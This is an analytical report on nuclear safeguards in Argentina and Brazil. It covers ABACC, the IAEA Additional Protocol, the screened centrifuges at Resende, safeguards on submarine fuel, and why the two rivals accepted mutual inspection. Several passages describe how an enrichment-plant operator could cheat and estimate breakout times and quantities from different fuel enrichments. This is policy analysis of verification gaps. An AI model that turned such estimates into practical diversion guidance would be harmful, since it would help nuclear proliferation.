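| Other buildings at a nuclear site | Inspectors normally go to agreed points | Inspectors may go anywhere on the site, with two hours' notice if they are already there and 24 hours' otherwise |
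| A place the state has never declared | Special inspection, by agreement or after a Board demand | The IAEA may ask to take environmental samples there on 24 hours' notice |

Under the protocol, a state can still cover equipment or restrict inspectors' routes to protect its secrets. If it cannot give access to an undeclared place, it may offer samples from nearby or other evidence. In the example of the secret plant, the protocol would mainly give the government more chances to make a mistake. The government would have to leave the centrifuge workshop out of its declaration, explain the missing uranium if anyone asked about the mine, and refuse or stall if inspectors asked to take samples near the plant.

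An Additional Protocol allows the IAEA to draw a broader conclusion about a state's nuclear material. The IAEA reports that in 2024, 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements in force, and 137 of these also had Additional Protocols. For 75 of the 137, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use, which means it had also found no sign of undeclared material or activity. For states without a protocol, including Argentina and Brazil, its conclusion covers only declared material. Signing a protocol does not guarantee the broader conclusion, because the IAEA must first gather and assess the extra evidence.

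### Why Argentina and Brazil have not accepted it

Brazil's main objection is that it is unfair for NPT members without nuclear weapons to keep accepting more inspection while the five nuclear powers keep their weapons. In its 2008 National Defence Strategy, Brazil refused further restrictions until those powers made progress on disarmament. Brazil (2026) told the NPT review conference in New York on 5 May 2026 that Additional Protocols are voluntary and that adopting one "cannot be treated as a condition for the exercise of Treaty rights".

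Brazil is right that the NPT requires a safeguards agreement and does not mention a protocol, but that doesn't settle what inspectors can know without one. In the same speech, Brazil cited the IAEA's repeated finding that nobody had diverted *declared* nuclear material as proof that its system works, but that finding cannot cover an undeclared plant.

The protocol would also bring the IAEA closer to the workshops where Brazil's navy makes centrifuges and to parts of its submarine project, both of which Brazil regards as industrial and military secrets. The protocol allows a state to shield sensitive equipment, but Brazilian officials may reasonably doubt that they could shield everything in a workshop whose entire output is secret.

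Supporters of ABACC also argue that it works because each country starts by trusting the other's declarations and then checks them. A system that hunts for undeclared activity, they say, turns inspectors into something close to intelligence agents and treats the host as a suspect. They also fear that the IAEA would take over the search and leave ABACC with little to do. They propose taking swipe samples more widely instead. Neither country currently uses high-enriched uranium or separated plutonium, so even a trace of either would suggest undeclared activity.

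The argument about trust is weak. Germany and Japan have long had protocols, and the supposed insult has done neither much harm. A regional agency can also keep its role under a protocol. Euratom is a party to its members' Additional Protocol, which came into force in 2004, and ABACC could be a party too. The proposal for wider sampling is stronger, because samples can reveal forbidden material without exposing the design of a machine. But somebody would need the right to collect them outside declared plants, which is one of the main things the protocol provides.

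Argentina has less to hide than Brazil and exports research reactors, so it may have more to gain from signing an additional protocol. But neither country has wanted to go first. They share a single safeguards agreement, and if Argentina signed alone, it would open its own sites to searches that Brazil refused. Brazil might see this as siding with the outside powers, and Argentina would lose the equal treatment that the arrangement depends on.

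### The exception for ABACC

In June 2011 the NSG tightened its rules on selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. Several members wanted to require every buyer to have an Additional Protocol. Argentina and Brazil were both members, and the NSG decides by consensus, so either could have blocked the change. Under the compromise the members reached, a buyer must have a protocol in force or, "pending this", be applying suitable safeguards agreements with the IAEA, including a regional system of accounting and control. The rule does not name ABACC, but its drafters wrote it to fit the two countries.

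Critics said the NSG had treated a system for checking declared material as a substitute for one that looks for undeclared material. They feared that other countries would ask for their own exceptions, and they stressed the words "pending this", which imply that Argentina and Brazil will eventually sign a protocol. Defenders see the rule as recognising that two inspectorates, one of them staffed by a former rival, already give good assurance.

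The critics are right that the two systems do different jobs. Having two inspectorates makes it harder to steal from a declared store, but helps much less with a plant that neither has a right to enter. Still, the practical damage has probably been small, because the rule covers only the most sensitive technology and both countries had already developed their own enrichment. The rule mainly eased the pressure on them to sign.

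### Where things stood in late 2026

Neither government appears to have changed its position. Brazil restated its own in a speech in May. At the same conference, Argentina defended the central role of IAEA safeguards, praised ABACC, and tied states' duties to the safeguards agreements that apply to them. Argentina, which has no Additional Protocol, was also chairing the NSG, which had tried to make the protocol a condition of sensitive sales. Tropepi (2026) addressed the conference on the NSG's behalf in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*.

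Outside pressure to adopt Additional Protocols continues. In a 2026 statement to the IAEA Board, *Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, the European Union called the protocols "indispensable" for assurance about undeclared material. It congratulated Guinea and Somalia on bringing theirs into force that year, but did not mention Argentina or Brazil. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which tracks countries' policies on nuclear weapons, also urges Argentina to conclude one.

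On 3 November 2026 the Liaison Committee, which oversees joint work under the Quadripartite Agreement, brought together the IAEA, ABACC, both foreign ministries and both nuclear regulators, according to ABACC. Brazil's regulator was the new National Nuclear Safety Authority, which has taken over regulation from the National Nuclear Energy Commission. ABACC's *21st Meeting of the Liaison Committee (LC) of the Quadripartite Safeguards Agreement* (2023) describes delegates reviewing the previous year's inspection results. The committee works out problems and can suggest changes to how much each agency inspects, but it doesn't change policy, and only the governments can accept an Additional Protocol.

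Two weeks later, on 18 November 2026, the IAEA's director, the Argentine diplomat Rafael Grossi, weakened the case that the protocol is essential. He called the inspection terms in a planned nuclear deal between the United States and Saudi Arabia "very satisfactory", although they do not include an Additional Protocol. According to Petronotícias' *Agência atômica aprova acordo nuclear entre Estados Unidos e Arábia Saudita*, the deal allows inspections at two hours' notice, but only at nuclear facilities. Brazil can now point to a second arrangement that the IAEA's director accepts without a protocol. The Saudi terms have the same gap as ABACC's, because inspectors can't visit a site they don't know about.

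## How are secret centrifuges and submarine fuel inspected?

Brazil screens off the centrifuges in its enrichment plants from both Argentine and IAEA inspectors, and it is building a submarine reactor whose design it treats as a military secret. In both cases, ABACC and the IAEA have to account for uranium inside something they aren't allowed to look inside.

### Outside the screens

Brazil enriches uranium at the navy's centre at Aramar and at a commercial plant at Resende, in the state of Rio de Janeiro. The commercial plant uses centrifuges the navy developed. The uranium arrives in steel cylinders as uranium hexafluoride, a compound that turns to gas when warmed. The gas passes through a cascade, a group of linked centrifuges that each enrich it slightly, and leaves as enriched product or depleted waste.

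Inspectors can check the uranium entering and leaving an enrichment plant without seeing the centrifuges. Making 100 kg of uranium enriched to 4 per cent takes 900 kg of natural uranium if the plant leaves 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in its 800 kg of waste. The 900 kg contains 6.4 kg of uranium-235, of which 4 kg should leave in the product and 2.4 kg in the waste. Inspectors weigh the cylinders, measure the enrichment of the uranium inside and check whether the figures agree.

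This check is precise. A plant that fuels one 1,000-megawatt reactor takes in about 1,280 kg of uranium-235 a year, and the IAEA expects the measurement error in an enrichment plant's material balance to have a standard deviation of 0.2 per cent, or about 2.6 kg. At the same 5 and 95 per cent odds as for the fuel plants, inspectors would notice a loss of about 8 kg, roughly a ninth of a significant quantity. Resende is smaller and supplies only part of the fuel for Angra 1, the smaller of Brazil's two power reactors.

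An operator could also cheat without taking anything from the declared stock. He could enrich undeclared uranium, perhaps straight from a mine, and remove the product before anyone weighed it. Or he could feed the plant's product back through the plant. A cascade that turns natural uranium into 4 per cent product multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by nearly six, so a second pass would bring the uranium to roughly 20 per cent, a third to nearly 60 and a fourth to nearly 90. Enriching 4 per cent uranium into enough material for one bomb takes about 1,800 separative work units, which a plant that fuels a 1,000-megawatt reactor performs in about a week.

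Annual accounting is too slow to catch a scheme that takes a week. In the early 1980s the IAEA and the countries then developing centrifuge plants agreed that inspectors could enter the cascade halls unannounced, within two hours of asking, which is too little time to re-pipe a cascade and clean up afterwards. Inspectors can look for cylinders connected where they shouldn't be, measure the enrichment of the gas and take swipe samples. Leaking uranium hexafluoride reacts with moisture in the air and leaves tiny particles with the same enrichment as the gas, so Brazil would find it very hard to explain even one particle enriched to 60 per cent.

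The screens affect these checks unevenly:

| How an operator might cheat | What would reveal it | What the screens hide |
|---|---|---|
| Removes declared uranium | Weights and enrichment of cylinders | Almost nothing |
| Makes high-enriched uranium | Swipe samples, gas measurements, unannounced visits | Altered connections between machines |
| Enriches undeclared uranium to 4 per cent | Undeclared cylinders, cameras, a plant working harder than its records show | The size of the machines, and so some evidence of the plant's capacity |

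### The quarrel over Resende

As part of its design check at Resende, the IAEA asked to see the centrifuges, and Brazil refused. The dispute became public in April 2004. Brazil offered the arrangement that the IAEA and ABACC had already accepted at Aramar, where panels hid the centrifuges but inspectors could measure the material going in and out. But Aramar was a small naval plant, and Brazil was planning to enrich on a commercial scale at Resende.

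Brazil said it was protecting a trade secret. Its rotors spin on magnetic bearings, which avoid the friction of mechanical ones, and officials feared that competitors would learn from a close look. Some American critics suspected that Brazil was hiding where the design came from, because the shape of the machines might have shown how much Brazil had relied on parts and blueprints bought in Europe. Both explanations could be true, and neither implies that Brazil was planning a bomb. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, said on a visit to Brazil that October that he was sure it had no such plans.

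In late November 2004 Brazil and the IAEA announced an agreement in principle. The IAEA gave up its demand to see the centrifuges, which Brazil kept covered, and Brazil let inspectors see the pipes, valves and connections around them. Brazil opened the plant in 2006.

It was right to insist on the pipes, because inspectors who know every pipe that enters or leaves a closed space can account for the uranium without knowing what happens to it inside.

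The compromise did weaken assurance in one respect. At a plant that fuels a 1,000-megawatt reactor, an operator who secretly did about 10 per cent more enrichment work than he declared could make 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium in a year. To detect this from the machinery, inspectors would need a good estimate of the plant's capacity. A centrifuge's output rises with the length of its rotor and roughly with the square of its speed. Seeing the casings, which Brazil kept hidden, would have helped inspectors by showing them the length but not the speed, so their estimate would probably still have been out by more than 10 per cent.

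Inspectors who don't know what Brazil's centrifuges look like are also less able to recognise parts for a secret plant in a customs record or a workshop photograph. This may matter more than what the IAEA lost at Resende, because the agencies have few ways to find such a plant in Brazil.

### A safer way to sample the gas

Inspectors traditionally froze a few grams of uranium hexafluoride into a metal tube and shipped it to a laboratory. The compound is radioactive, and on contact with moist air it gives off hydrogen fluoride, which is highly corrosive and toxic. Because airlines and customs offices treat it as hazardous, samples can wait a long time for transport.

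ABACC developed an alternative, the ABACC-Cristallini method, named after the Argentine chemist Osvaldo Cristallini. The inspector passes a little of the gas through a small plastic tube containing pellets of alumina, a porous ceramic. The uranium reacts with the pellets and stays on their surface as a stable solid, uranyl fluoride. A laboratory then dissolves the solid and measures the uranium's enrichment. The tube holds less uranium and much less fluorine than a traditional sample, so it is easier to ship, store and throw away. ASTM International, which publishes technical standards, has adopted the technique.

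The method suits plants whose centrifuges are screened from view because the inspector needs access only to a sampling point on the pipework or a cylinder. It measures how enriched the uranium is but not how much there is, so someone still has to weigh the cylinders.

### Uranium that goes to sea

Inspectors can accept screens around the centrifuges because uranium passes through a cascade quickly and comes out where they can measure it. Submarine fuel is harder to inspect because it stays in the reactor for years, and the submarine may be at sea when an inspection is due.

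Brazil's navy has wanted a nuclear-powered submarine since the 1970s, mainly because it could stay submerged far longer than a diesel one. The Bilateral Agreement protects propulsion as a peaceful use of nuclear energy, and the two governments negotiated Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement to deal with the fuel.

Article 13, in the text published by the Centre for International Law, requires a state that wants to use nuclear material for propulsion to tell the IAEA through ABACC. The state must promise that the material will not go into weapons or other explosives, and that using it for propulsion breaks no earlier safeguards commitment. The state and the IAEA then agree on "special procedures" that replace the normal ones while the material is in use. The state must keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the material. Normal safeguards resume as soon as the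 material goes to any other nuclear activity.

The same article limits what the IAEA can ask for. The arrangement may cover only matters such as timing, procedures and reporting. It may not require the IAEA's approval of the submarine, give the agency classified knowledge of the project or "relate to the use of the nuclear material therein". Yet Article 2 obliges the IAEA to verify that nobody diverts the material to weapons, so the negotiators have to reconcile that duty with these limits.

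Other NPT members without nuclear weapons have a similar clause. Laura Rockwood, who spent twenty-eight years in the IAEA's legal office, compares the two versions in *Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (2017). The standard clause refers to the "non-application" of safeguards to "non-peaceful" activities. Argentina and Brazil asked for "special procedures" instead, because they had promised to put all their nuclear material under safeguards and did not regard propulsion as non-peaceful. Their wording favours inspectors slightly, since it is harder to argue that "special procedures" can mean no procedures at all. Their clause is also tighter than the standard one, which ends its list of subjects for the arrangement with "etc.".

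Rockwood also concludes that Brazil can't exempt material from safeguards by declaring it naval, and must first reach an arrangement with the IAEA. The drafters of the standard clause agreed that enrichment, reprocessing, transport and storage are not military in themselves, so these activities remain under safeguards even when the uranium is meant for a submarine. Resende and Aramar therefore stay open to inspection.

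The dispute is over the next stage, when a factory turns enriched uranium into fuel whose shape and composition the navy wants to hide. In the late 1980s, when Canada considered buying nuclear submarines, it raised the question of when uranium should be released from safeguards. One of its options would have released it before it left Canada to be enriched abroad. The IAEA wanted the release to come as late as possible. Canada dropped the project before the two sides reached an arrangement, which left Brazil without a precedent.

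### The talks since 2021

Brazil wrote to the IAEA on 10 December 2021 to open discussions under Article 13. According to the IAEA's *Propulsión nuclear naval* (2023), its director's report to the Board, Brazil submitted a proposal in May 2022 and named the facilities involved, including a land-based prototype of the reactor. That October, IAEA and ABACC staff visited some of them. In November the IAEA presented its own proposal, designed to protect what Brazil considered sensitive while letting inspectors confirm that the fuel had not gone elsewhere.

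Progress then depended on design information that Brazil was slow to supply. States must give the IAEA this information early when they plan a nuclear facility, and on 9 May 2023 the IAEA reminded Brazil of the rule in a letter to ABACC. Brazil sent preliminary information sixteen days later.

The next report, the IAEA's *Propulsion nucléaire navale* (2024), records four more meetings between May 2023 and November 2024. In September 2024 Brazil supplied updated information on the prototype, and the three parties tried out a procedure for checking its construction without exposing secrets. Checking now lets inspectors compare the building with the drawings before anyone loads fuel or closes off rooms. The IAEA also proposed technical ways to protect classified details of the fuel.

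The same report describes an inquiry in which the IAEA worked around Brazil's refusal to sign an Additional Protocol. When President Emmanuel Macron visited Brazil in March 2024, news reports said that France would keep helping with the submarines. The IAEA could not demand protocol declarations from Brazil, so it wrote to France, which has a protocol and must report some nuclear exports. Five months later, France replied that its help since 2008 had concerned the submarine's conventional parts.

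By November 2025 the talks had accelerated, according to a statement to the Board by the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna, *IAEA11月理事会(議題5(e) 海軍原子力推進(ブラジル))ステートメント* (2025). But in May 2026, after four years of regular consultations, Brazil still described the special procedures as under development.

The submarine is even further behind. In August 2026 President Lula visited Aramar, where workers are assembling the reactor, and promised more money (Correia 2026, *Lula promete recursos para submarino nuclear e alerta para fuga de cérebros*). A month later, *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* (Petrov 2026) reported a thirteen-year delay and a navy funding shortfall of US$194 million a year. The programme has cost nearly 40 billion reais since 2008 (Army Recognition, *Brazil wants 3 nuclear submarines to cut response time*).

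The Federation of American Scientists' *Prospects for Safeguarding Brazil's Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* describes commentators who treated the submarine as imminent and wanted new rules in place before other countries followed. The delay leaves time to write good rules, but less than the 2038 date suggests, because the prototype on land will need fuel first.

### The stock that inspectors can't measure

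Critics fear that a government could hide the first steps towards a bomb inside a naval fuel programme. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, calls the standard clause a loophole in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation to the IAEA's Comprehensive Safeguards* (2026). He warns that the programmes of Australia, Brazil and South Korea will together put thousands of kilograms of enriched uranium outside the IAEA's accounts. He worries about the example they set for other countries, and about inspectors losing track of material they can't later verify. He also reports that Brazil's talks have made more initial progress than Australia's, although other IAEA members still don't know what the procedures will be.

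Brazil replied at the NPT conference that the submarine will carry conventional weapons, use low-enriched uranium and pose no proliferation risk. Defenders of the existing rules add that the standard clause was written for this case, and that only the procedures still need to be worked out.

The choice of fuel makes a difference, but "low-enriched" covers all uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent. The secret plant of a thousand centrifuges imagined earlier would need about thirteen months to make material for one bomb from natural uranium. Starting with 4 per cent fuel, it would need a little over four months and about 670 kg of uranium. With fuel just below 20 per cent, it would need about five weeks and less than 130 kg. The operator would also have to convert the fuel back into gas, which takes only ordinary chemistry. Brazil's assurance would be stronger if it committed to a ceiling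 near 5 per cent.

Submarine fuel contains enough uranium-235 to matter for safeguards. A reactor producing about 50 megawatts of heat, roughly as much as Brazil's prototype, burns some 60 grams of uranium-235 a day at full power, or more than 20 kg in a year of continuous running. A core that lasts several years must contain several times that yearly amount.

Australia plans to use weapon-grade uranium, which needs no further enrichment for a bomb. But it will receive the reactors as complete welded units, and it has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel. Brazil's fuel is much less useful for a bomb, but Brazil makes it at home and owns centrifuges that could enrich it further. The fuel will be most vulnerable between the enrichment plant and the reactor, when it is still easy to handle and the navy least wants inspectors to examine it. Once it has been in a running reactor, it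 is too radioactive to remove secretly.

Inspectors could narrow the gap without learning the design. They could measure the uranium before it enters the fuel factory, account for the scrap that comes out, and seal the finished fuel in opaque containers until they watch the navy load it. At refuelling they could check that the same number of containers comes back. It is not publicly known whether Brazil will accept these steps. If it does, the fuel would go unmeasured only after the reactor is closed with the fuel inside. Removing it after that would mean shutting down the submarine and cutting into it in a dockyard that satellites can watch.

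### What Argentina gains and loses

Throughout this process, ABACC is Brazil's channel to the IAEA. It passes on the notices and design information, takes part in the meetings, and checks the construction of the prototype alongside the IAEA. But Article 13 leaves the arrangement to Brazil and the IAEA. ABACC does not have to agree to it, so Argentina cannot use ABACC to veto it.

ABACC's rules may also turn out to be more lenient than the IAEA's. Rockwood notes that the annex to the Bilateral Agreement suspends ABACC's inspections, its access to operating records, and the usual notices and reports while nuclear material is in use for propulsion. ABACC keeps a record only of the material's total quantity and composition, and of any transfers abroad. The procedures Brazil negotiates with the IAEA could therefore give IAEA inspectors more access to the naval fuel than Argentina's inspectors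 have.

Argentina accepted this exemption knowingly. Its own 1985 proposal had left room for nuclear propulsion, and the exemption would also apply to any nuclear vessel Argentina might want. In return, Argentina keeps access to the two enrichment plants that the submarine programme depends on. Its inspectors can follow the uranium until the special procedures begin and measure it again when they end, so how much oversight Argentina loses will depend largely on how late Brazil and the IAEA agree to start those procedures.

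## Why did each government accept inspection by its rival?

In 1990 Brazil agreed to let Argentine engineers inspect plants that its navy had built in secret. Argentina agreed to let Brazilians inspect its plants too, and the next year it accepted an exemption for submarine fuel that mainly suited Brazil. Historians and political scientists credit the bargain to democracy, debt, American pressure, friendship between presidents and several other causes. Most of these were real, but we can compare them by checking which were present when the two governments accepted mutual inspection and absent when they did not. The governments might have accepted it on any of three occasions when they signed nuclear agreements, but did so only on the third.

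| | May 1980 | November 1985 | November 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they agreed | Technical cooperation | A working group | Common accounts and mutual inspection |
| Argentina's president | A general | An elected civilian | An elected civilian |
| Brazil's president | A general | A civilian, not directly elected | A directly elected civilian |
| Dispute over the Itaipu dam | Settled | Settled | Settled |
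| Argentina's enrichment | Secret | Public | Public |
| Brazil's enrichment | Secret | Secret | Public |

### Why the two began to cooperate

Generals governed both countries in 1980, so the return to democracy can't have started the thaw. Mallea and colleagues make this point against scholars such as the political scientist Etel Solingen, who placed the main breakthroughs after civilians took over. A more likely trigger is the settlement of the dam dispute in October 1979, which left the two countries with no active disagreement over land or water.

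Argentina and Brazil had never been bitter enemies. Carasales (1995), in *The Argentine-Brazilian Nuclear Rapprochement*, points out that they had fought only one war, in the 1820s, and had settled a hard border dispute by arbitration. Their armies still planned for another war, but each seems to have expected to lose it. In the first year of Sarney's presidency, Brazilian officers briefing the foreign minister, Olavo Setúbal, on the danger from Argentina told him that Brazil's ammunition would last five hours and that the army would have to fall back to Curitiba before making a stand. Roberto Ornstein, the former Argentine nuclear official, heard this story at the Rio conference in 2012 and replied that Argentines had imagined the Brazilians strolling into Buenos Aires. Argentina had left its border provinces short of roads and bridges to slow a Brazilian advance.

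This mildness helps to explain why an agreement was possible, but not why it came when it did, since the rivalry was just as mild in 1970. Two political scientists, Charles Kupchan and João Resende-Santos, explain the timing by Argentina's decline. As Spektor (2015) summarises their view in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*, Argentina nearly went to war with Chile in 1978, lost a war to Britain in 1982 and could no longer keep pace with Brazil's economy, so it tried to commit its stronger neighbour to an agreement while it still could. This fits the fact that Argentina made most of the proposals for mutual inspection, but it doesn't explain why Brazil, the stronger country, would agree to them.

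Brazil's reasons are clearer in the papers from 1979 and 1980. In August 1979 Héctor Subiza, head of the Latin American department of Argentina's foreign ministry, listed reasons why Brazil might now want a nuclear agreement. Brazil's nuclear programme with West Germany was slowing down and had left technicians idle. Brazilian scientists and officers doubted that West Germany would ever hand over the technology it had promised. The United States had been attacking the German deal for years, and only Argentina had offered Brazil even lukewarm support. The following January Carlos Castro Madero, the head of Argentina's atomic energy commission, argued that an agreement would help refute American talk of an arms race.

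The two nuclear industries also had things to trade. Brazil's power reactors needed enriched fuel and Argentina's ran on natural uranium, so each country's engineers had experience that the other's lacked. In June 1974, a month after India's nuclear test, the director of Argentina's first nuclear power station, Jorge Cosentino, showed a group from Brazil's war college around it and invited Brazilian technicians to learn whatever they wished there. *Rethinking Nuclear Cooperation in Argentina's and Brazil's Competition for Prestige, 1972–1980* treats that tour as the start of lasting cooperation. By March 1980 the head of Brazil's state nuclear company was proposing that Argentina supply tubes for nuclear fuel and lend uranium concentrate, and that Brazil make heavy reactor parts and enrich uranium up to 20 per cent for Argentina's research reactors.

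Contact between engineers was not enough. In November 1976, more than two years after Cosentino's tour, Brazilian officials rejected an Argentine proposal for a joint declaration on nuclear energy, partly because they still had hopes for the German deal. They changed their minds after Carter had damaged that deal and the dispute over the dam had been settled.

James Doyle, John Redick, Mitchell Reiss and Paulo Wrobel conclude that common resentment of the non-proliferation rules outweighed any fear the two countries had of each other. Januário (2019) similarly attributes the cooperation to a shared belief in autonomy and development. Both explanations fit the 1980 agreement, but that agreement provided for no inspections. A shared dislike of foreign inspectors does not readily explain why each country accepted inspectors from the other.

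### From cooperation to inspection

Brazil declined when Argentina proposed mutual guarantees in November 1985, even though both presidents were civilians, both economies were in deep trouble, and both countries resented the United States as much as ever. Any explanation of the 1990 agreement therefore has to include something that changed in those five years.

One possible explanation concerns the strength of Brazil's president. *Civil-Military Affairs and Security Institutions in the Southern Cone* (2004) states most fully the view that civilian leaders used the new agreements against their own armed forces. It calls the need to stabilise relations with the military the "prime motivating force". One of its mechanisms is omnibalancing, political scientists' term for a leader looking abroad for help against threats at home.

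Brazil's military programme needed controlling, but its president, a general, stopped one reckless proposal without a treaty. Shortly before the generals gave up power, the air force minister, Délio Jardim de Mattos, proposed that Brazil explode a nuclear device on 14 March 1985, the day before the first civilian president was due to take office. He wanted to use the enriched uranium that Brazil had bought from China for research reactors, though he conceded in his paper that the country lacked the technical means. The diplomat Luiz Augusto de Castro Neves, who had to draft a reply, recalled that President Figueiredo called the idea "Délio's madness" and told his staff to forget it.

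Sarney was in a weaker position than Figueiredo. Voters had not elected him, and he owed his office partly to the army minister, General Leônidas Pires Gonçalves, who had ruled that the vice-president should succeed when Tancredo Neves died. Rubens Ricupero, an adviser to Sarney, thought Sarney could not have pursued the rapprochement if Leônidas had actively opposed it. Sarney later claimed that the armed forces had disobeyed his order to close the Cachimbo shafts, though Castro Neves suspected him of trying to make his own record look better.

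The nuclear agencies gave President Sarney little help. Castro Neves said that each agency favoured inspecting another agency's programme. The navy was willing to open up the air force's, and the air force would have opened up the nuclear energy commission's. The air force had also spent money meant for uranium enrichment on decorating its commanders' offices. Common accounts would record all the agencies' uranium in one set of books that the president's civilian officials could read. This would help any president who doubted what his officers told him, but Sarney lacked the authority to impose it. Collor, who won a direct election in 1989, agreed to common accounts eight months after taking office.

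The argument is weaker for Argentina. Ornstein insisted that the armed forces had no part in the country's nuclear development. As a navy captain, he had a reason to say so, but one agency did run the whole programme. Alfonsín's party thought nuclear power risky and unnecessary, and he brought the agency under control by cutting its budget, without needing Brazilian inspectors.

Collor also had to win over the navy, the service best able to block him. According to *The Denuclearization of Brazil and Argentina* (2018), both countries were ready to give up peaceful nuclear explosions but wanted to keep nuclear propulsion. Spektor writes that the navy won the contest for money and authority over Brazil's programme and was the only service that argued against building weapons. The Bilateral Agreement therefore banned nuclear explosives that the navy did not want and protected its submarine. The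 exemption for naval fuel that now troubles inspectors was probably one of the concessions needed to get inspections at all.

Both governments had economic reasons to accept inspection. Solingen argues that leaders whose supporters depend on foreign trade and investment have more to lose from a suspicious nuclear programme. Spektor found that both finance ministries had come to see their countries' programmes as an obstacle to investment. The debt crisis alone can't explain the decision, because it was already severe in 1985, years before they accepted inspection. But in 1989 voters in both countries chose presidents who promised to end inflation and who went further than their predecessors in opening the economy. Menem even considered selling off much of the Argentine nuclear programme.

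Argentina and Brazil accepted inspection by each other because they needed to convince foreigners that their nuclear programmes were peaceful. A shortage of money could explain closing a plant, but not paying for a neighbour's engineers to count the uranium in it. Carasales, who knew many of the negotiators, notes that until 1989 the two countries signed no document containing the words "inspection", "control" or "safeguarding". They had reassured each other with visits, exchanges and joint projects, and seem to have been fairly satisfied, but outsiders were not. At the Montevideo meeting in October 1989, most participants from outside Latin America thought the cooperation was meant to distract attention from two suspicious programmes. By 1990, Carasales writes, officials in both countries could see that the rest of the world would not be satisfied without real verification.

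Carasales denies that foreign pressure was decisive, saying that both countries had got round American export controls by finding other suppliers or making the equipment themselves. He was an Argentine ambassador and had little reason to describe his country's choice as a concession, but the history partly supports him. When American pressure was harshest, in the late 1970s, it drove both countries to build secret enrichment plants. By 1990 that pressure was harder to resist, because both countries had less money and suppliers had tightened their rules. Menem had also decided to align Argentina with Washington after a century of coolness, so he gained from a policy that he knew the Americans would welcome. Mallea and colleagues add that American diplomats had for some time made it known that they would accept mutual inspection even if both countries stayed outside the NPT.

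Spektor argues that Brazil opened up to Argentina to resist the international rules, using the two countries' cooperation as a shield. Ornstein similarly said that Argentina made its 1985 proposal because it wanted to clear its name without accepting IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities, and that only an agreement with Brazil would allow this. By 1990 this protection had nearly disappeared, since Collor and Menem were about to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. Mutual inspection no longer kept the IAEA out, but it gave the two countries their own agency to deal with the IAEA and spared them from signing the NPT, which they had denounced for twenty years.

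Friendship between leaders played a larger part before 1990 than in that year. Alfonsín and Sarney visited each other's secret plants, and Ricupero thought their bond sincere, although neither spoke the other's language well and they rarely wrote. The witnesses in Rio doubted that Tancredo Neves would have gone as far. Shortly before he was due to take office, Neves asked the head of Brazil's nuclear energy commission whether Brazil was prepared to react if the Argentines did something unacceptable. Menem and Collor, who agreed to inspections, had no such history together, and the friendship between Alfonsín and Sarney had, if anything, made inspections seem less urgent.

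Specialists can more plausibly be credited with designing the inspections than with the decision to accept them. Nuclear Engineering International credits the nuclear experts on the joint committee with working out the system that Menem and Collor adopted. This is plausible because neither president could have written rules for material balance areas. But in Brazil, the organisations that employed these experts had spent years trying to have the inspectors sent to each other's sites instead of their own.

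### Did Brazil have to catch up first?

Brazil refused inspection in 1985, when its officials judged Argentina to be ahead. It accepted in 1990, three years after announcing that it too could enrich uranium. Carasales says one cause was that the two programmes had reached a "roughly similar level". The witnesses in Rio went further and thought Brazil had to catch up before mutual inspection was possible.

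A government that is behind has good reason to be more reluctant to accept inspection. Inspectors would show its rival exactly how far behind it was, and it would worry that the gap might become permanent. It also has less protection if the other side cheats, because the main penalty for cheating under the Bilateral Agreement is that the victim is free to build a weapon too, and that threat depends on how quickly the victim could build one.

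Suppose that inspectors discover a violation after D months, that the cheat needs C months from its first forbidden step to having enough material for a bomb, and that the victim needs V months and starts only when it hears the news. Then

Cheat's head start = D + V − C

If detection takes three months and each country needs twelve, a cheat's head start is 3 + 12 − 12 = 3 months. When the two countries are equally fast, the head start always equals the detection time, so better inspection directly shortens it. If one country needs twelve months and the other thirty-six, the faster one gains a head start of 3 + 36 − 12 = 27 months by cheating. If the slower one cheats, its head start is 3 + 12 − 36 = −21 months, meaning that the victim finishes twenty-one months before it does. The same treaty and inspectors therefore protect the faster country but not the slower one, which would want to catch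 up before signing if it understood this.

The figures are invented, and in 1985 neither country was anywhere near twelve months. *Rethinking Nuclear Cooperation* dates Argentina's first successful enrichment, of a one-gram sample, to February 1981 and Brazil's to March 1982. By 1985 Brazil was testing a cascade of nine centrifuges. Even if each had performed five separative work units a year, like the machines in the secret plant imagined earlier, the nine would have needed 120 years to make material for one bomb. Brazil was probably not as far behind in enrichment as its diplomats believed, since Pilcaniyeu lacked the electricity to run at any scale. But the diplomats were comparing whole programmes, and Argentina had a longer record of building and exporting reactors.

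So part of what changed in 1987 was Brazil's standing relative to Argentina. Brazil had enriched uranium five years earlier, but its nuclear officials still saw themselves as chasing Argentina. Castro Neves remembered a technician at a review of the programme writing *y = f(x)* on the blackboard and explaining that Brazil was y and Argentina was x. That fits Ricupero's remark that the announcement had tied the game.

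Brazil's papers from 1985 support him. Its diplomats told the Argentines they were declining because of foreign pressure, but they told Sarney that parity was also a concern, and officials are usually more candid with their own president than with a foreign delegation. Brazil had reason to fear a frozen gap, even though Argentina was not proposing to limit anyone's research. Brazil was buying centrifuge parts and blueprints in Europe, which would have been harder once its plants were open and suppliers knew what the parts were for.

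Collor differed from Sarney in so many ways that comparing 1985 with 1990 doesn't clearly show how much parity mattered. Comparing Sarney's own decisions is more useful. In 1985, when Brazil was behind, he put off mutual guarantees. In 1988, seven months after announcing that Brazil had caught up, he showed Alfonsín the enrichment centre at Aramar. Parity probably helps to explain why Brazil opened Aramar, but the evidence isn't conclusive. Brazil had already invited Argentine inspectors to the navy-run institute in São Paulo in December 1986, and by 1988 Sarney also had a visit of Alfonsín's to repay.

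The witnesses' view that a lagging country needs to catch up before it lets inspectors in explains the inspections less well. Sarney stayed in office for two and a half years after the announcement without agreeing to them. The view also fits Argentina poorly, since by 1990 Argentina was arguably the one behind. It stopped building its reprocessing plant that year, its atomic energy commission had lost much of its budget, and its enrichment plant used far more electricity than Brazil's centrifuges. On that view, Argentina should have hesitated. Menem pressed ahead because he did not want to compete with Brazil and was considering selling parts of the nuclear programme, so being behind gave him little reason to delay.

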